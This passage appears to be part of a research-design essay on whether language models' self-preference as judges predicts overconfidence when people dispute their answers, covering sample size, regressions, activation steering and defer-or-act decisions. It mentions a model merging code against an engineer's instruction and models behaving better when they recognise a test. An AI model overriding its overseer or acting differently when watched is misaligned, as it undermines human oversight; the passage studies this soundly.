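These calculations assume that the models are independent, but models from one family share training data and methods, and are often built from the same earlier model. Testing five sizes of Qwen therefore probably provides less evidence than testing five unrelated models. *PhyloLM* (2024) measured how closely language models are related and used that alone to predict about 48% of the variation in their benchmark scores.

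Suppose a study has 30 models in six families of five, and family accounts for 60% of the differences on both measures. If the two measures are otherwise unrelated, the sample provides about as much information as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.6 × 0.6), or 12, independent models, and can reliably detect only correlations above about 0.73. Models in the same family can still differ a lot. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-nano needed 91% accuracy before it would act on half of its cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5-mini.

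Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) addresses it with a model that estimates one correlation between language families and another within them. In its example, two grammatical features were clearly correlated between families, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.86. Within families the interval ran from −0.67 to 0.98, too wide to tell whether they were correlated. A study of language models could easily be inconclusive too. You et al. ran one of their tests on 46 models, but these came from only nine developers, and with nine independent points a study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.82 or stronger.

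Giving one model many personalities doesn't solve this. Okada and colleagues used 800 agents, but all of them were Llama 3.3 70B with different attitudes to risk.

#### What would count for and against

A positive correlation would support the link if it survives the controls and appears within model families as well as between them. The self-preference surplus should also predict overconfidence better than a simpler measure, such as how many questions the model gets wrong.

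A correlation near zero counts against the link only if the study is large. With 58 independent models and the better measurements, an observed correlation of zero would rule out true correlations above about 0.36. With 16 models, the observed correlation alone would have a margin of error of about 0.50 either way.

Judges that can't tell good answers from bad could also distort the comparison. Including two such judges raised the apparent self-preference in Chae and colleagues' study from 0.003 to 0.18 points. Researchers should therefore set a minimum standard for judges before they see the results.

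### Following an answer from grading into a dispute

An engineer would rather know which of a model's functions to distrust than how the model ranks against others. To find out whether a grading test provides that information, researchers would have the model grade its own wrong answers and also discuss them with people who disagree. They would do the same with another model's answers that contain the same mistake.

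| | The model's own faulty function | Another model's function with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model judges | It compares the function with a correct one, without names | It makes the same comparison |
| A person challenges it | The function is in the model's own turn, and the engineer objects | The prompt says another model wrote the function, and the engineer makes the same objection |

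In the bottom row, both the real author and the stated author change. Chae and colleagues separated their effects by also attaching false labels, and two more conditions would separate them here. The first would put the other model's function in the model's own turn, and the second would attribute the model's own function to someone else.

A regression can then test whether the model's preference as a judge predicts which wrong answers it keeps:

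log-odds of keeping the wrong answer = a + b₁ × surplus + b₂ × baseline + b₃ × difficulty + b₄ × own + b₅ × (surplus × own) + model + question

The baseline is the probability the judge gives to the other model's wrong answer, and the surplus is how much more it gives to its own wrong answer. "Own" is 1 when the person challenges the model's own answer and 0 otherwise. The last two terms account for differences between models, and between questions, in how likely a model is to concede.

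The conjecture predicts that b₅ is positive, meaning that a larger surplus goes with the model defending its own answers more than the other model's. The total effect of the surplus on the model's own answers, b₁ + b₅, should also be positive. If this total is 3, for example, a model that keeps 40% of its wrong answers at zero surplus would keep about 55% at a surplus of 20 points.

If b₂ is positive but b₅ is close to zero, the model defends whatever looks right to it, no matter who wrote it. The grading test could still help the engineer, but blind spots would explain the result better than self-preference would. If only difficulty matters, she could skip the test and distrust the model on hard problems.

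Kumaran and colleagues used a similar regression to check that models declined questions because of low confidence and not just because the questions were hard. They measured difficulty as the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered correctly, with the options in a different order each time. For disputes, difficulty should be measured with several models other than the one under test.

Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which answer it wrote. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), recognition and self-preference correlated at 0.63 across about 6,700 cases of illegitimate self-preference. Adding recognition to the regression would show whether the model mainly defends the answers it recognizes as its own.

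The experiment needs many wrong answers. To distinguish a rate of 55% from one of 40% takes about 170 in each group, or 340 in total. Qwen2.5-72B made only 115 across the math, knowledge and coding tests in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

Researchers should also include disputes in which the model is right and the engineer is wrong. Otherwise, they can't tell a model that is overconfident in its bad answers from one that never changes any answer. Each answer should get only one objection. In an early pilot by Guey and Bougault, models were given several near-duplicate fixes for each draft and accepted only about 44% of the good ones, often because another edit had already solved the problem. With one fix per draft, they accepted 84%.

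### Changing self-preference

Neither of these experiments can show that self-preference and overconfidence share a cause. To test that, researchers have to change one and measure whether the other changes too. The most developed tool for this is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's internal activity while it runs.

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used steering to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama and GPT-3.5 each summarized 1,000 news articles. Llama then chose the summary it judged better in each pair, either without labels or with labels showing which summary was its own. A majority vote of three other models determined which summary counted as better. The researchers dropped pairs where a judge's verdict changed with the order of the summaries.

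They made vectors in two ways. The contrast method takes the model's average internal activity when it judges without bias and subtracts its average when it is biased. The optimization method starts with the model's most biased choices and adjusts the vector to make the model more likely to pick the other summary. For comparison, they also tried a written reminder about self-preference and fine-tuned Llama to choose the summaries the other judges preferred.

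The table shows how many of Llama's verdicts each method changed. A perfect method would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the others.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reminder | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimization, authors labeled | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Contrast, authors labeled | 97% | 93% | 20% |
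| Optimization, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Contrast, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |

Three of the four vectors changed 97% of the unjustified votes, but they also changed many correct ones. The contrast vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's votes for its own summaries, justified or not, so they seem to make it choose the other summary whether or not it is better. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions in the model's activations, or may be nonlinear.

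The figures for the reminder look wrong, because I doubt a reminder could reverse every justified vote and no unjustified one. The figures would make more sense as the share of correct votes that stayed the same, so I'm also less sure of the last two columns for the other methods.

A more serious problem is that people often disagreed with the other judges about which votes were unjustified. Human reviewers checked 283 of those judges' decisions and agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% in the cases where the judges had found that Llama wrongly favored itself. By the reviewers' standard, Llama was right in more than half of those cases, and steering it away from its choice made the verdict worse.

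#### Using steering to test the link

A better experiment would use questions with answer keys and a model with a clear bias to change, such as Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen2.5-72B on knowledge questions. Researchers would build the vector by contrasting wrong answers that have large surpluses with those that have small ones, so that it reflects authorship more than difficulty. They would then use it to strengthen or weaken the model's self-preference on new questions and have people dispute the model's answers.

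Before testing the model in disputes, the researchers should check that steering changes the surplus but not the model's accuracy, its grading of other models' answers or its confidence in answers nobody disputes. They should also steer with a random vector of the same size for comparison, because any disturbance might change the model's behavior.

Steering a model with a vector like the contrast vectors in *Breaking the Mirror* could easily produce a false positive. If the vector makes the model favor "the other one" in any comparison, the model will choose its own answers less often as a judge and defer more often to people who disagree with it. Measured self-preference and overconfidence would both fall, even if they were unrelated. To rule this out, the experiment should also have people dispute answers the model attributes to someone else, and should include disputes in which the person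 is wrong.

The vector could also work by lowering the model's confidence in general. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a direction in Gemma 4 31B associated with stated confidence, separate from the confidence implied by its probabilities. Steering toward low confidence made the model decline more questions. Researchers could find a similar direction in their own model and subtract it from the self-preference vector. If the resulting vector no longer affects disputes, the original was probably acting through general confidence.

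The experiment would support a shared cause if weakening self-preference made the model less overconfident about its own disputed answers but not about another model's, and strengthening self-preference made it more overconfident about only its own. It would count against a shared cause if the surplus fell from 20 points to zero while overconfidence hardly changed. With 200 disputes, each run with and without steering, the study could detect an average change of about 5 points if individual changes have a standard deviation of 25.

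#### Other ways to change it

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models rarely give. Instructions can be given through any interface but seem too weak to reduce self-preference enough. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT to be "neutral and unbiased", it was still about 84% more likely to favor a job candidate aligned with itself than one aligned with a rival. Changing the stated author, as Chae and colleagues did, is more promising for closed models, though it shows only the label's effect, not what would happen if the model had less self-preference.

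Fine-tuning changed the fewest correct votes in *Breaking the Mirror*, but it also trained the model to judge better, which could reduce overconfidence by itself. Training a model to recognize its own text, as Panickssery and colleagues did, might strengthen self-preference, but it would need the same checks.

### Letting the model act, ask or defer

The experiments so far measure the model's confidence and whether it keeps its answer. Researchers should also test whether it treats its own judgment as final by giving it a decision to make. After the engineer objects to its function, the model could merge the function, ask her to test it first, or use her version.

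Suppose merging a broken function loses 10 points, testing loses 2, and discarding a working function loses 4. If the model's function works with probability p, the expected losses are 10 × (1 − p) for merging it, 2 for testing it and 4 × p for using her version instead.

| Chance that the function works | Merge it | Ask her to test it | Use her version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 2 | 3.8 |
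| 63% | 3.7 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 17% | 8.3 | 2 | 0.7 |

The model should merge the function if its chance of working is above 80%, defer if it is below 50%, and ask in between. In the earlier example, the chance is 63% after her objection, so the model should ask. Its score is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best choice, so merging scores 1.7. If she has run the function and its chance of working is only 17%, merging scores 7.6.

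This follows the rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), under which a model should defer to an expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's plus the penalty for asking. It shouldn't defer whenever it is unsure, because the expert may be no better. *CATWAY* (2026) works out similar rules for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse.

The model should also state the probability that it is right. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks for a probability and a choice between acting and holding back in the same reply, with the rewards stated. If the engineer's model merges and says 95%, its confidence explains the choice. If it merges and says 63%, it is acting on less certainty than the costs justify, and the experiment would have to test separately whether self-preference predicts that. In one version, she should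 also tell the model not to merge without her approval, so that merging would override her however confident it is.

Models often handle stated penalties badly, so some of these choices will be poor evidence of confidence. When You et al. set the penalty for asking an expert so high that asking was never worthwhile, 28 of 46 models clearly still asked on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. Some experiments should therefore include a choice that is bad at any level of confidence, to identify models that ignore the penalties.

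In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but letting it also reason at length raised it to 78.8%. Giving the model precomputed expected scores is riskier. In one version of a test by You and colleagues, including them in the prompt made three models 6 to 36 points less accurate on the questions themselves. The model should answer the question before it sees the costs.

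The tone of a model's own reasoning can also affect its choice. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted confident or doubtful language into models' reasoning and compared how often they delegated. The median difference was 20.6 points, and whether a problem was affected had little to do with whether the model could solve it alone. Researchers should therefore repeat each dispute several times, so that a chance expression of confidence doesn't decide the result.

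### What could make the results misleading?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, both as a judge and in disputes. If some models recognize tests more often than others, those models would score better on both measures, and a comparison across models would find a correlation even without a real link. Researchers could reduce this risk by placing the disputes in ordinary work, such as a real code review with a bug the engineer already knows about. They could also ask the model in a separate conversation how likely each transcript is to come from a test, then check whether the link holds among the transcripts it rates as unlikely to be tests.

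Objections from scripted or simulated people can carry much less or much more information than real ones. Recorded objections from real people are better, but the model can't ask those people follow-up questions. Live conversations matter most when the model asks the engineer what she saw, because a test that used recordings would penalize it for rightly asking.

The best models may make too few mistakes to study. A model that is right 97% of the time would need more than 11,000 questions to produce 340 wrong answers. Harder questions would produce more mistakes, but few people could correct the model on them, and those who could might be experts the model defers to anyway.

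It may be easier to give the person information that the model lacks. The engineer can run the model's function on a real batch of invoices and see that one is missing, even if the model is the better programmer. Researchers can plan such cases in advance and vary how much of the evidence she shows the model. They would then know how confident the model should be, including on tasks where it usually outperforms her.
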